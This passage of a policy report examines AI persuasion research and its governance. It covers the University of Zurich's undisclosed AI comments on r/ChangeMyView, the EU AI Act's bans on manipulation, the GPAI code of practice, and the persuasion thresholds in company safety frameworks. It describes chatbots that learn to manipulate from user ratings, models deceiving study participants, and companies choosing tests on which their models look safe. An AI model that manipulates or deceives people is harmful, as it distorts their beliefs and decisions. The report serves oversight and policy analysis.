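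The study's code and replication materials are public. Williams and colleagues also released their code, arguing that it combines established techniques and adds little to what models can do. That argument is reasonable for code, which a competent programmer could rewrite, but weaker for trained reward models and large collections of conversations labeled with belief shifts. Researchers could restrict access to those to approved auditors and still publish the methods, average results and tests. The benefit of restricting access would be modest, because the reward model added only 0.63 points to companies' own models, but auditors would lose little.

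### Consent and the Zurich experiment

Studies that measure persuasion can themselves manipulate people. From November 2024 to March 2025, University of Zurich researchers secretly posted more than a thousand AI comments on r/ChangeMyView as an experiment. For some comments, another model first inferred personal details such as the user's age and politics from their earlier posts. The forum bans undisclosed AI comments, and the researchers told its moderators only after the experiment had ended. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish.

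The researchers argued that asking for consent would have made the experiment unrealistic, and that society needed to know about the risk. People do respond differently when they know they are talking to a persuasive chatbot. But other researchers have found ways to deceive participants with fewer ethical problems. Costello and colleagues recruited people for a study, let a model lie to some of them, then told them about the lies and corrected the false claims. On Reddit, anyone could read the comments, so the researchers could not be sure that a correction would reach everyone affected.

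A forum experiment could also ask for consent in advance. Members might agree to receive some AI-written replies over the next few months, without learning which ones until the end. Volunteers may be more suspicious than ordinary users, which would probably make the measured effect too small. That underestimate is acceptable, especially since the Zurich results are now of limited use. Without a full published study, other researchers can't properly check the claim that the accounts outperformed about 98% of users.

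### European Union rules

The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since 2 February 2025. According to Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator, the ban on harmful manipulation applies only if all of these conditions hold:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
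3. The aim or the effect is to materially distort people's behaviour.
4. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* describes a related ban on systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Gullibility is not on that list, so this ban might not protect the susceptible 2% in Williams and colleagues' experiment. The ban on manipulation might protect them, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that it applies even when nobody intended to manipulate, so it could cover a chatbot that learns to manipulate from users' ratings.

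Each condition needs its own evidence. A detector can help show that a chatbot used deceptive techniques, but not that it distorted anyone's behaviour. An experiment can show the distortion if it measures what people do as well as what they believe. This ban does not prohibit open and honest persuasion, however effective it is.

The EU also has a voluntary code of practice that helps developers of the most advanced models comply with the Act. Its drafters state in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to these duties. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that "harmful manipulation" is one of four risks these companies must always assess. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the text of the chapter, defines it as strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large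 populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions, through methods that include persuasion, deception and messages tailored to individuals. This definition is broader than hidden influence because it can include open persuasion.

Companies must evaluate a model before releasing it, and usually must also bring in independent evaluators. The evaluators need access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and they have to use the methods a malicious user could, which may include further training. A thorough test of manipulation could therefore require a company to train its own model to be more persuasive, using the kind of reward that makes influence measures risky. The company would need to protect this model as it would any other dangerous version.

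The code lets companies decide which levels of risk are acceptable. Since published persuasion tests rank models so differently, a company could choose a test on which its model looks safe. Requiring several tests, including one with human participants, would make this harder.

### Company safety frameworks

The three leading Western developers treat persuasion differently in their frameworks for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release without extra safeguards. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The new threshold covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm on a large scale. Dementaviciute and colleagues cite the company as one of the developers that now test for manipulation before release.

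OpenAI, by contrast, dropped persuasion as a risk category when it revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The first version, from December 2023, had made persuasion one of four categories of serious risk, which is why the company tested o1 with MakeMePay. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion in other ways, such as investigating influence operations and banning the use of its models for political campaigning. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 acknowledged the risk of highly persuasive models but left it out of the company's commitments, on the grounds that the capability was not yet understood well enough.

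A ban on political campaigning can work when the company can see how customers use its model. It can't stop someone who trains a downloaded model, and it doesn't cover a chatbot that becomes manipulative through its own training. A threshold for the model itself covers such a chatbot, but outsiders can't check a term like "substantially" until the company says how large a belief shift counts, in which people, compared with what, and how long afterwards.

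All three companies signed the EU code in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore agreed to assess harmful manipulation in the models the code covers, although OpenAI's 2025 framework and Anthropic's 2024 framework set no threshold for it.
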